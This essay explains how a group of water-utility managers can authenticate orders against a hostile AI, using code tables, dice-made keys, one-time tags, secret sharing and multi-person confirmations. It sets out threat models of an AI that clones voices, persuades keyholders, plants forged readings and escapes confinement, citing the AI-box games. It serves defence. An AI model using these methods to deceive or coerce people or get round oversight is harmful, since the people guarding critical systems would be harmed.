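Hopper and Blum tested the scheme by attaching it to a Coke machine in their department, which gave a free drink to anyone who passed the test. Users had to remember 15 positions out of 200 and answer seven challenges. In a week, 54 people made 195 attempts and succeeded 155 times, taking almost three minutes on average. The best attack the paper describes searches through sets of half the secret positions. The Coke machine's version has about 55 trillion such sets of eight. A computer checking a trillion a second would finish in about a minute if it had enough memory. Hopper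 and Blum suggest 19 positions out of 1,000 for real security. At that size, Daniel would need more than eight minutes to read out each challenge at two digits a second, and Ruth's reply would be a single digit.

Blocki, Blum and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Human Computable Passwords*, replaced the long list with a richer secret. Ruth memorises a random digit for each of 100 pictures. A challenge shows her fourteen of them, ten in a numbered row from 0 to 9 and four more at the side. In their worked example, she does the following:

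1. She adds the digits for the first two side pictures, lightning (9) and a dog (3), and keeps the last digit of 12, which is 2.
2. She finds picture 2 in the numbered row and recalls its digit, 7.
3. She adds the digits for the other two side pictures, a man standing on the world (4) and a kangaroo (5).
4. The total is 16, so she answers 6.

Six such answers make a six-digit response. Blocki memorised 100 pictures in about two hours and, after practice, took 7.5 seconds per answer. The picture chosen in step 2 depends on secret digits, so a listener can't write down one simple equation for each answer.

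Blocki and colleagues gave a solver program two and a half days on an ordinary computer to recover the secret from random challenges and their answers. With 30 pictures, it failed with 100 answers but succeeded in less than two and a half hours with 300. With 50 pictures, it failed with 1,000 answers and succeeded in seven hours with 10,000. With 100 pictures, it failed even with 10,000. A better method might need fewer answers, and Blocki and colleagues describe one that could be feasible at this size. But at six answers a call, collecting 10,000 would take the managers more than 1,600 calls.

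An adversary with unlimited computing power needs far fewer answers to work out the secret. The secret is 100 random digits, and each answer can reveal one digit's worth of information, so roughly 100 answers, or seventeen calls, are enough. If Ruth had memorised the digits as a plain list and read out six per call, they would have lasted sixteen calls. Calculating the answers therefore adds almost no protection against this adversary, although against weaker ones it multiplies the number of calls the secret can protect.

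Blocki and colleagues also assume that a computer shows the user genuine random challenges. An adversary posing as Daniel can choose the challenges itself, and may then be able to work out the secret from a number of answers roughly proportional to the number of pictures. Ruth's answer also doesn't depend on any order she wants to give, so the adversary can still relay her answer and attach its own order.

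### Tables on paper

Paper avoids most of this arithmetic, because looking up a random number takes no skill. Soldiers have long used printed tables to check radio calls. On the American DRYAD sheets, each row contains the letters A to Y in scrambled order. One operator calls out two letters. The other finds the second letter in the row for the first, and replies with a neighbouring letter. An impostor has about a one in 25 chance of guessing the reply, and each sheet is valid for only a few hours.

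Ruth and Daniel can make a table that also protects the content of the order. They give each call a line and each possible order a column, and fill every cell with six random digits. Line 17 might have 402918 under "stop pump 4" and 775130 under "open the main valve". To stop the pump, Ruth says "line 17, stop pump 4, 402918". Daniel checks the cell, and they both cross out the whole line. If the adversary cuts in and tries to turn this into an order to open the valve, it has to guess 775130. Hearing 402918 doesn't help it, because Ruth and Daniel rolled the dice separately for each cell. Its chance of guessing correctly is one in a million, as with a six-digit one-time tag, and the managers don't have to do any arithmetic.

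The table takes more space than a tag. With ten possible orders, each line needs 60 random digits, whereas a tag modulo a six-digit prime needs two six-digit numbers and can protect any of almost a million messages. The table is still better for a group that needs only a few urgent orders. It also remains useful after a line is reused, while reusing the two numbers would make a tag insecure. If Ruth accidentally uses line 17 for two different orders, the adversary learns two cells and still knows nothing about the other eight.

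As with tags, Ruth and Daniel still need a separate sheet for calls in each direction and an expiry date on each line.

### Sealed authenticators in nuclear command

Governments use codes printed on paper or plastic for their most serious orders. According to published accounts of the American system, the president carries a card, nicknamed the biscuit, whose code identifies him to the officers who would transmit a nuclear order. An opaque cover hides the code until he snaps the card open. Some accounts say the card also lists meaningless codes, so he has to remember which entry is real. With ten entries, a thief with one guess would have a one in ten chance of picking the right code.

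Further down the chain, missile crews keep sealed authenticators in a safe with two locks, one for each officer. When an order arrives, both officers open the safe, break the seal and compare the code inside with the one in the message. The National Security Agency prepares the matching codes in advance. The crew doesn't have to recognise a voice, and a stranger who knew the whole routine would still lack the code.

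A good seal shows whether anyone has read the card, because reading it means damaging the seal. Someone could photograph an open sheet in Ruth's wallet without leaving a mark. The seal helps only if someone inspects it. Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under President Clinton, wrote in his 2010 memoir that the president's codes went missing for months around 2000. An official was supposed to see them every month, but an aide kept saying that the president was busy. The Pentagon found out when it was time to replace them.

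The managers could copy much of this with envelopes signed across the flap and a monthly inspection, but not the agency, guards and couriers that keep fresh codes arriving.

### Choosing between memory and paper

Kerckhoffs wanted people to memorize the key, without written notes. Gantmann and Akhawe quote his remark that people agreed about his last three requirements but not his first three, so the ban on notes was already disputed in 1883.

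Paper can hold far more secret material than memory can. A table with 40 lines and ten orders contains 2,400 digits, or about 8,000 bits, while the participants in Bonneau and Schechter's experiment learned 56 bits. Ruth also needs a separate secret for each of her nineteen colleagues. Nineteen 56-bit codes would be extremely hard to memorize, but nineteen sheets of paper fit in an envelope.

Secrets kept in memory are harder to steal than secrets kept on paper. Hopper and Blum point out that thieves can take pads of one-time passwords. A visitor who photographs Ruth's sheets can impersonate her to nineteen people without her noticing. Nobody can photograph what she remembers, though someone may still persuade or force her to say it.

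She can protect the paper with a short memorised number. Suppose she and Daniel both know 530274, which they never write down. When the line to read is 402918, she adds the two numbers digit by digit without carrying and says 932182. Someone who has only the sheet cannot produce that answer. But if he also records the call, he can subtract 402918 from her answer to get the memorised number, and then use it with every other line. He can do the same with an old recording if the used line is still legible. They should therefore cut off and burn each used line instead of crossing it out, and treat the memorised number as a way to gain time after a theft.

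Secrets on paper and secrets in memory are lost in different ways. Ruth could lose all her sheets at once in a fire or with a lost bag, but she would know it had happened, and a spare set may be in a safe elsewhere. She would forget a memorized secret gradually, and may discover this only when Daniel is waiting for an answer. If she falls ill, her deputy can open the envelope but can't recover a secret from her memory.

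Replacing either kind of secret is slow because the managers have to meet. Armies can do it faster because they have a chain of command. Bonneau and Schechter mention that Roman soldiers learned a new watchword every night, and that by the Second World War sentries used three words that changed every day. On D-Day, these were "flash", "thunder" and "welcome". Paper is easier to replace than a memorised code, because the managers can hand over a year's supply in minutes, whereas a code takes days of practice. They can also burn the old paper afterwards, while there is no way to deliberately forget an old code.

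This coalition should rely mainly on secrets kept on paper. Each manager could also memorise two words chosen by dice, to authenticate a single call when the sheets are out of reach.

### Computers that generate predictable numbers

Filling the tables by hand is slow. With ten ten-sided dice, Ruth and Daniel need 240 throws for 2,400 digits, which takes 40 minutes at ten seconds a throw, including the writing. If the twenty managers work in ten pairs and change partners until everyone has worked with everyone else, the nineteen rounds take almost thirteen hours, or twice as long if each pair wants a separate sheet for each direction. A computer could print all the sheets in a minute, so the managers will be tempted to use one.

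But they can't tell by looking at the sheets whether the computer's numbers are random. A generator known as Dual_EC_DRBG, which the American standards agency NIST approved in 2006, shows the danger. It kept a secret number *s* and used two public constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on an elliptic curve. It derived its output from *s·Q* and its next secret number from *s·P*. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed out that whoever chose the constants might know a number *d* for which *P* = *d·Q*. That person could take a piece of output, reconstruct *s·Q*, and multiply it by *d*:

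*d* · (*s·Q*) = *s* · (*d·Q*) = *s·P*

This gives the attacker the generator's next secret number, from which they can compute all later output. The generator omitted 16 bits of each output, so the attacker had to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is trivial. To anyone who didn't know *d*, the output looked nearly random.

In 2013, newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had planted the weakness. NIST withdrew the generator the following year, after it had been the default in a widely used security toolkit. In 2015, Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Someone had replaced the constant *Q* with another, presumably to use the same back door.

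Accidents can be just as damaging. From 2006 to 2008, a mistaken edit to the Debian version of Linux left its security software able to generate only 32,768 different keys of each common type and size. These keys looked like any others but had at most 15 bits of randomness.

A capable AI that has got into the managers' computer can replace the random numbers with ones it already knows, or read the sheets on their way to the printer. The managers can make this harder by buying a new computer and never connecting it to a network, but they would still be trusting everyone who designed, built and delivered it.

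### Mistakes with dice

Dice have faults too, but the managers can understand and correct them. Suppose one manufacturer's dice show a six a quarter of the time. The word for five sixes then comes up once in 1,024 rolls instead of once in 7,776, which reduces each word from 12.9 bits to 10.

People can also bias a key when they convert rolls of fair dice into numbers. Suppose Ruth wants a key from 0 to 100 for her tags. Three dice can fall in 216 ways, so she numbers these from 0 to 215, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. The remainders from 0 to 13 each arise in three ways, while the others arise in two. The adversary's best guess therefore succeeds one time in 72 instead of one in 101. Ruth can avoid this by rolling all three dice again whenever the number is 202 or higher.

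Loaded dice matter less if Ruth and Daniel each bring their own die. Each rolls without seeing the other's result, and they add the two numbers, subtracting six if the total is more than six. If she has 4 and he has 5, they write down 3. If at least one die is fair and the rolls don't affect each other, every result is equally likely, however loaded the other die is. They can safely use a computer in the same way. They print a sheet of digits from it, roll a ten-sided die for each one, and write down only the last digit of each sum. Fair dice correct for a bad generator, so they don't have to trust the computer. This takes as many rolls as using dice alone, so adding the computer's digits mainly protects against bad dice.

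### Whether sensors could predict a roll

Someone who measured a die throw exactly could in principle predict how the die would land, and even ordinary coin tosses show a slight bias. František Bartoš and colleagues reported in 2023 that in 350,757 coin tosses, the coin landed on the side it started on about 50.8% of the time. For an observer who saw the starting side of each toss, a 40-toss secret would have about 39 bits instead of 40.

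Dice that bounce are harder to predict, since each bounce magnifies any error in the measurements. If every bounce multiplied an error in the die's angle by ten, an error of a thousandth of a degree would grow to 100 degrees after five bounces, enough to bring up another face. Shaking the dice in a closed cup adds many more collisions and hides the dice from cameras. The managers should not accept a roll that hardly bounces, because it is easier to predict.

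An observer with such good sensors would rarely need to predict the roll, because a cheap camera can read the dice once they stop. Prediction would matter only if the adversary could watch the throw but not the result. In a room with sensors, the managers are much more likely to lose the secret because Ruth reads the numbers aloud to Daniel near a phone, or because a camera records the sheet as he writes. They should leave every device outside, roll in a covered box, and pass the result across without speaking.

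## How a coalition can lose a secret that nobody guessed

Ruth and Daniel can roll dice in a covered box to make a key that no model of either of them can predict, but they can still lose it without anyone guessing it. In the 1940s, Soviet diplomats and spies enciphered many of their cables with one-time pads, which no amount of computing can break if the users never repeat a page. But in 1942, the manufacturer printed thousands of pages twice. American codebreakers noticed the repetition, and in a project later named Venona, they read at least part of about 3,000 messages.

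### Why the members have to meet

Maurer proved that two people can't authenticate each other by exchanging messages if an eavesdropper starts out knowing everything they know. So the twenty managers need at least one channel that the adversary doesn't control, and for most groups that channel is a meeting.

The adversary controls the lines the managers use to arrange the meeting. It can imitate the organiser's voice and move everyone to a hotel where someone has already hidden microphones. It can't send a copy of Ruth, but it can pay someone to impersonate a manager whom few of the others have seen. So the managers should admit only people whom at least two members already know by sight. They can also gather at one address and then roll a die to choose one of six nearby buildings for the meeting.

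If someone can't attend, another member can carry the sheets to him in a sealed envelope, but that member could also lose them.

### Short strings read aloud

Engineers have tried to make the meeting unnecessary. Two phones can use the Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a fresh key over an open line, but the exchange doesn't show who is at the other end. *Isolated-Word Confusion Metrics and the PGPfone Alphabet*, a paper about an early program for encrypted calls, gives the example of Alice, who is staying at a hotel where the hostile Mike works. Mike reroutes her call to himself and places his own call to Bob. Mike then shares one key with Alice and another with Bob, so he can decrypt each sentence, listen to it, and encrypt it again for the other person.

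Alice and Bob can catch Mike by checking that they have the same key. Reading out a long key is tedious and error-prone, so later systems use a short authentication string calculated from it. *Security and Usability Aspects of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks on ZRTP* (Petraschek, Hoeher and colleagues, 2008) describes this string as the most important protection in ZRTP, a protocol for internet calls. A string of two words, each from a list of 256, provides 16 bits, so if Mike is in the middle, Alice's and Bob's strings will match by luck only one time in 65,536. He can't search for keys that produce matching strings, because one phone has to commit to its half of the exchange before receiving the other half.

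A code word works in anybody's voice, as long as it stays secret. A short string still works if Mike hears it, but Bob has to be sure that Alice is the one reading it out. If Mike can replace her two words with two others in her voice, both callers will hear what their own screens show. In *Pour one out for "voice authentication"*, a message to a cryptographers' mailing list, Bonneau (2015) wrote that experts had long thought the assumption that nobody could do this was shaky.

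*Wiretapping via Mimicry* (Shirvanian and Saxena, 2014) showed two ways to imitate a victim's voice. An attacker can rearrange pieces of recordings in which the victim read out earlier strings, or use a few minutes of her ordinary speech to convert another voice into hers. SPIES Lab, Saxena's research group, reports that short strings are more vulnerable to these attacks than longer speech.

Callers also make mistakes when nobody is imitating a voice. *On the Security and Usability of Crypto Phones* (Shirvanian and Saxena, 2015) separated the caller's two tasks, comparing the strings and recognising the speaker. In an online test with 128 people, participants missed an attacker about 30% of the time when the strings were two words long. *CCCP* (Shirvanian and Saxena, 2017) proposed that software transcribe the spoken string and compare it for the caller. This removes one source of error,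 but a transcript doesn't show who spoke.

According to *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications* (2017), an attacker with full control of the voice channel may succeed every time, except when a user rejects a matching string by mistake, which happened in up to about 20% of cases. Voice cloning has since made that attacker much more realistic, so the managers can't rely on strings read over the telephone.

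Strings work well in person, where nobody needs to recognise a voice. Ruth and Daniel can hold their phones side by side and compare the screens, and a hidden microphone would pick up nothing useful. But the resulting key is only as strong as the mathematical problem behind the exchange, and it is stored on both phones, so it could be stolen from either one.

Newer systems still need an earlier trusted contact. *CallShield* (2026), a system that authenticates callers over the audio itself, considers attackers who fake the caller's number and inject synthetic speech. It assumes users already have devices equipped with the system, and compares this to online banking and earlier secure phones, whose users first exchange credentials over a separate channel.

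### Cameras, screens and compromised phones

After the meeting, each manager takes sheets of numbers into a home with many devices, where one photograph is enough to copy a whole table.

RAND, an American research institute, describes a similar difficulty in a report on protecting AI companies' research. A company can keep a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on a few guarded servers, but research insights also exist in people's heads and conversations, and can leak through a remark or a visible screen. RAND still thinks practical precautions can make the problem manageable. The managers' keys are easier to guard than ideas because nobody needs to discuss them, but they are even smaller. Limiting how much data can leave a building may slow the theft of a huge model, but it would do little to protect a six-digit code that someone can say in three seconds.

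Ruth is more likely to leak a key by trying to be careful than by being careless. She might photograph the sheet as a backup, or work out a tag on her phone's calculator. Encryption doesn't help if the adversary's software is running on that phone, because encryption protects the call only between the two phones.

Keys also protect only decisions that people make. The adversary doesn't need to telephone anyone if it has broken into the computer that runs pump 4.

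### Relayed answers and genuine orders

A tag stops an impostor from relaying Daniel's question to the real Ruth and attaching her answer to the impostor's own order. But the tag also has to establish who should obey.

Suppose all twenty managers share one supply of keys. The adversary calls Ruth, pretending to be Daniel, and says that a pipe in his city is about to burst. She tags "stop pump 4" for him. The adversary passes the order and the tag to Maria, whose own pump 4 supplies a hospital, and Maria verifies the tag as correct. If each pair of managers had its own key, Ruth's tag for Daniel would almost certainly fail when Maria checked it. Members who share a key have to include the recipient's name in the message they tag.

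The adversary can also trick Ruth into using her key, without stealing it. It might show her forged sensor readings and call her in an engineer's voice until she believes that pump 4 is spreading poison. She then sends Daniel an order with a valid tag. Daniel can use the tag to verify that the order came from her, but he can't use cryptography to check whether the order is wise.

### A code word that nobody asked for

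Elizabeth Benz of Buffalo, New York, had discussed a safe word with her family three weeks before a scammer called her. According to WKBW's local television report *Buffalo mother targeted in AI voice scam*, she answered a call from an unknown number and heard what she thought was her 16-year-old son Fred, sobbing that his friend was dead. A man then told her that Fred had walked in on a drug deal and that she had to stay on the line and not involve the police.

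Her family called the police anyway. Fred's location app placed him at a football game, and friends there said he was with them, but he wasn't answering his phone. His brothers drove to the game, found him and sent back a picture. By then, Benz had agreed to meet the caller at a supermarket. WKBW says the caller demanded $2,500, while the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, retelling the story later, gives $7,500. Standart adds that in her shock, Benz didn't think to ask for the word.

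She is probably not unusual. In The Standard's *20 minutes of terror AI boosts US voice impersonation scams*, Amit Gupta of the security company Pindrop says the callers only need to create enough uncertainty and urgency "that the victim acts before verifying", and the voice clone doesn't have to be perfect.

A longer key doesn't help when someone skips the check. Suppose a manager under pressure forgets it one time in fifty. Even if the code has six random digits, a false order has at least a one in fifty chance of succeeding. If the adversary calls all twenty managers, the chance that at least one forgets is 33%.

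The coalition can make the check harder to skip. If Daniel keeps the key to the valve room in the same sealed box as his code table, he will have the table in front of him before he can touch the valve. The managers can also rehearse with false alarms, including some that imitate the voices of people they love.

Friends Against Scams, a British campaign, suggests using a different phone when following the usual advice to hang up and ring back, because criminals can sometimes hold the first line open. This doesn't help against an adversary that controls every line. Fred's brothers avoided this problem by driving to the game, which the man on the telephone couldn't prevent.

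### Threats

An adversary without a body can still blackmail Ruth with real or forged material, or hire someone to threaten her. Some organisations prepare for this with duress codes, which look valid but warn the recipient. Ruth and Daniel could put ten numbers in each cell of their table instead of one, and memorise which position holds the real number. Using any of the other nine would warn the recipient that someone is forcing the sender.

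Under Kerckhoffs's principle, we assume the man threatening her knows all this. If he takes the sheet and picks a number himself, he has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly and otherwise raises the alarm. But he can also wait to see whether Daniel obeys, and hurt her if Daniel doesn't. She knows this when she decides which number to give, so a duress code helps only a member who is willing to take that risk.

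Ruth would be safer if her key alone were not enough. Threatening her would then achieve little unless someone threatened several of her colleagues at the same time.

### One key for twenty people, or for two hundred

Suppose each member has a 1% chance this year of losing whatever keys she holds, whether to a camera, a compromised phone or a threat, and that these losses are independent of one another. A key shared by everyone stays secret only if every member keeps it. For twenty members, the chance of a leak is

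1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If each member independently has a 1% chance of exposing a shared secret in a given period, the chance that at least one of them does so is 18% for a coalition of 20 and 87% for a coalition of 200. Nobody knows the true rate, but a much lower one only postpones the problem. At 0.1% per member, the chances are 2% and 18% in each period, and they add up over time.

If each pair has its own key, there is still an 87% chance that somebody in a group of 200 will lose her sheets, but she exposes only the keys she shares. In a group of twenty, that is 19 of the 190 keys, or 10%, and in a group of 200, it is 199 of 19,900, or 1%. The key that Ruth shares with Daniel can leak only through one of them, so its chance of leaking is about 2% however large the coalition grows.

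If each pair needs 40 minutes to fill a table with dice rolls, 200 people need 199 rounds, or about 133 hours, to give every pair its own key. They could instead split into ten groups of twenty, with pairwise keys inside each group and among ten liaison members, which takes only 1,945 keys. But an order from one group to another would then pass through two liaisons, and the adversary would have to deceive or compromise only one of them.

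### Three confirmations out of five

For the most dangerous orders, Daniel can name five colleagues and act only if at least three confirm, each with a value from a separate key. To forge the order, the adversary needs three of the five keys. With an independent 1% risk for each, the chance that it has at least three is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. The first term counts the ten ways to lose exactly three keys, and the others cover the loss of four or five.

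This calculation leaves out Daniel. He needs copies of all five keys to check the values, so someone who photographs his sheets can forge every confirmation he receives. If he too has a 1% chance of losing his sheets, the risk is back to about 1%. A second person at the plant could hold a different set of keys and check the order separately. The adversary would then need both sets, which reduces this part of the risk to 1 in 10,000. Digital signatures also solve the problem, since Daniel would hold only public keys, but they again depend on computers and unproven mathematics.

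Requiring confirmations also makes a true order easier to stop. If each of the five colleagues can be reached nine times in ten, at least three will answer 99% of the time. But an adversary that controls the lines can block the calls. The managers may therefore want to require three confirmations for opening the main valve, but only one for stopping a pump that they can restart within minutes.

### Why leaks are rarely independent

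The figure of 1 in 100,000 is correct only if losing one key makes the loss of another no more likely. Suppose the five colleagues all keep their keys on the same model of phone, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a software flaw exposes every phone of that model. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher, and adding more colleagues with the same phone will barely reduce it.

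Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Paper avoids the software flaw, but if all the pairs fill in their tables in one hall, a single hidden camera may record every sheet. The managers could have some pairs make their keys on another day in another building. They should also choose the five people who confirm from pairs that made their keys in different sessions.

Persuasion is also a shared cause of failure, because the same adversary is talking to everyone. Suppose it has a 10% chance of persuading any one of five colleagues to confirm a false order. If they decide independently, it persuades at least three of them about one time in 117.

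Now suppose that one time in ten, the adversary finds a story good enough to persuade each colleague 80% of the time, and that otherwise it persuades each one only about 2% of the time. Its average success with one person is still about 10%. But when it has the good story, it nearly always gets three confirmations, so its overall chance is about one in eleven, hardly lower than its chance of persuading one person.

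The colleagues can restore some independence by relying on different evidence. One could look at the pump, another could ask an engineer in person, and a third could read a gauge that has no network connection. If all five read only the same alarming report, requiring five keys protects them little more than requiring one.

### How secret sharing differs

A coalition can also divide one secret among several people. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. To share the number 42 among five people so that any three can recover it, Ruth draws two random numbers, say 17 and 5, and uses them in the formula

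*f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x* + 5*x*² (mod 101)

She gives the first person *f*(1), which is 64, and the second *f*(2), which is 96. The other three get *f*(3), *f*(4) and *f*(5), which are 37, 89 and 50. The first three people can recover the secret by taking three times the first share, subtracting three times the second and adding the third: 192 − 288 + 37 = −59, which is 42 modulo 101. Two people can't learn anything about the secret, because for every possible value from 0 to 100, exactly one formula of this form fits their two shares, so all 101 values remain equally likely. As with the one-time tag, this holds however much computing power they have.

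Secret sharing protects a secret while it is stored. The managers could use it for the combination of a safe that contains their spare code sheets, so that no single thief or frightened member could open the safe. But once three people have combined their shares, the whole secret is in one place, and anyone who is in the room or has compromised the calculator has it. Three separate confirmations avoid this because nobody combines the keys, and each confirmation approves a particular order.

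The basic method also doesn't show whether the shares are genuine. If the third person says 38 instead of 37, the group gets 43 and may not notice.

### How persuasive AI is

There is now good evidence that AI systems can change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was an AI or a human.

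The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, and the best could win £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then came back and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their conversations. Even after this training, the AI moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

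The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the same length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

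This suggests an easy precaution, though nobody has tested it on keyholders. If every call must end once the order and the tag have been given, the adversary has little time to make many claims. Speaking also slows the adversary down, since saying 294 words takes about two minutes. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, so the rule would reduce the danger, not remove it.

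The AI also persuaded people to give money to charity. In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. These effects faded, but that wouldn't hinder an adversary that needs Ruth's agreement for only a minute. In the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

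The experiments didn't measure whether anyone would give up a secret. The participants had no rule to follow and no colleagues depending on them, and the most they could lose was a pound. Changing one's mind about a policy after hearing new arguments is often reasonable, but Ruth knows that nobody has an honest reason to ask for her key, so any request for it should make her suspicious. A 13-point shift on an opinion scale can't be converted into the probability that she would comply.

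The experiments may also understate the danger, because they used strangers and single short text conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience trusts. The managers' adversary can speak to Ruth in Daniel's voice for months, so it doesn't have to compete with a persuader she trusts.

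A few games from the 2000s come closer to the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, played a confined AI in text conversations and tried to persuade volunteers, some of whom had money at stake, to let it out. By his own account, he succeeded in three games out of five. He didn't publish the transcripts, and the stakes were far lower than a city's water supply. Still, a human persuaded people who had agreed to play because they were sure they would refuse.

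### Whether physical limits can protect a coalition

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, summarise a 2025 RAND report that takes a more hopeful view. They hypothesise that people can build reliable safeguards even against a superintelligence, because computation, information theory and physics would still limit it. They don't claim that a perfect defence is possible.

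In the example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan wants to intercept. AIvan's assumed abilities grow step by step, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. The defenders respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment against radio signals, adopting post-quantum ciphers and finally using a one-time pad made from true randomness. With each layer, AIvan needs more time, computing or energy, and somebody is more likely to notice the attack.

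The layers don't all rest on equally strong limits. Only the pad's security is proven, and a coalition that wants to confirm orders should end with one-time tags or a random table instead. New physics would not affect the proofs for pads or tags, but both proofs assume that the keys are secret, and new physics might help the adversary see into the room where people make them.

Sceptics reply that safeguards such as offline computers and shielded rooms already fail against human attackers, so a superintelligence should easily defeat them. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges whose control systems had no internet connection. It could spread on USB drives that people carried between machines. Shielding a room against radio signals doesn't stop someone from carrying a secret out on paper.

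This objection is strong against an offline computer, which still needs data and software from elsewhere, but much weaker against a sheet of dice rolls, which can't run programs. Similarly, the Venona codebreakers exploited a manufacturer's mistake but could do nothing with pages that the Soviets had used only once. Past failures are therefore good evidence that people will mishandle keys, but not that greater intelligence can defeat a properly handled key.

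Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that an AI that relies on persuasion may fail and risks detection. They add that requiring several people to authorise an action, or to combine shares of a secret, makes the attack harder. Some who doubt the rest of the proposal find this part more convincing.

Persuasion that usually fails can still succeed if the adversary keeps trying. An adversary with a 1% chance per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Requiring several keyholders greatly reduces the danger if they judge independently. If the same story works on most of them, the adversary's chance could be nearer to one in eleven than to the one in 117 expected from independent judgment.

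Ruth may also fail to notice an attack. A failed attempt to persuade her may look like an ordinary talk with a worried colleague, and a sheet looks the same after someone has photographed it. Even if she notices, she has to warn nineteen people over lines that the adversary controls. Her warning needs a tag, because otherwise the adversary could stop the coalition from acting by sending false warnings. But someone who has stolen her sheets can produce the same tags and tell everyone that all is well. She could keep separate warning codes, one for each colleague, in a sealed envelope elsewhere. The others should trust a valid warning over any later message until they see her in person.

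The sceptics also object that protecting a whole country's infrastructure would take years of testing and the cooperation of people who don't yet believe in the danger, and that AI may advance faster than that. But twenty managers who already take the danger seriously need only a weekend, some dice and a room without devices, though they have to meet before the adversary can follow them there.
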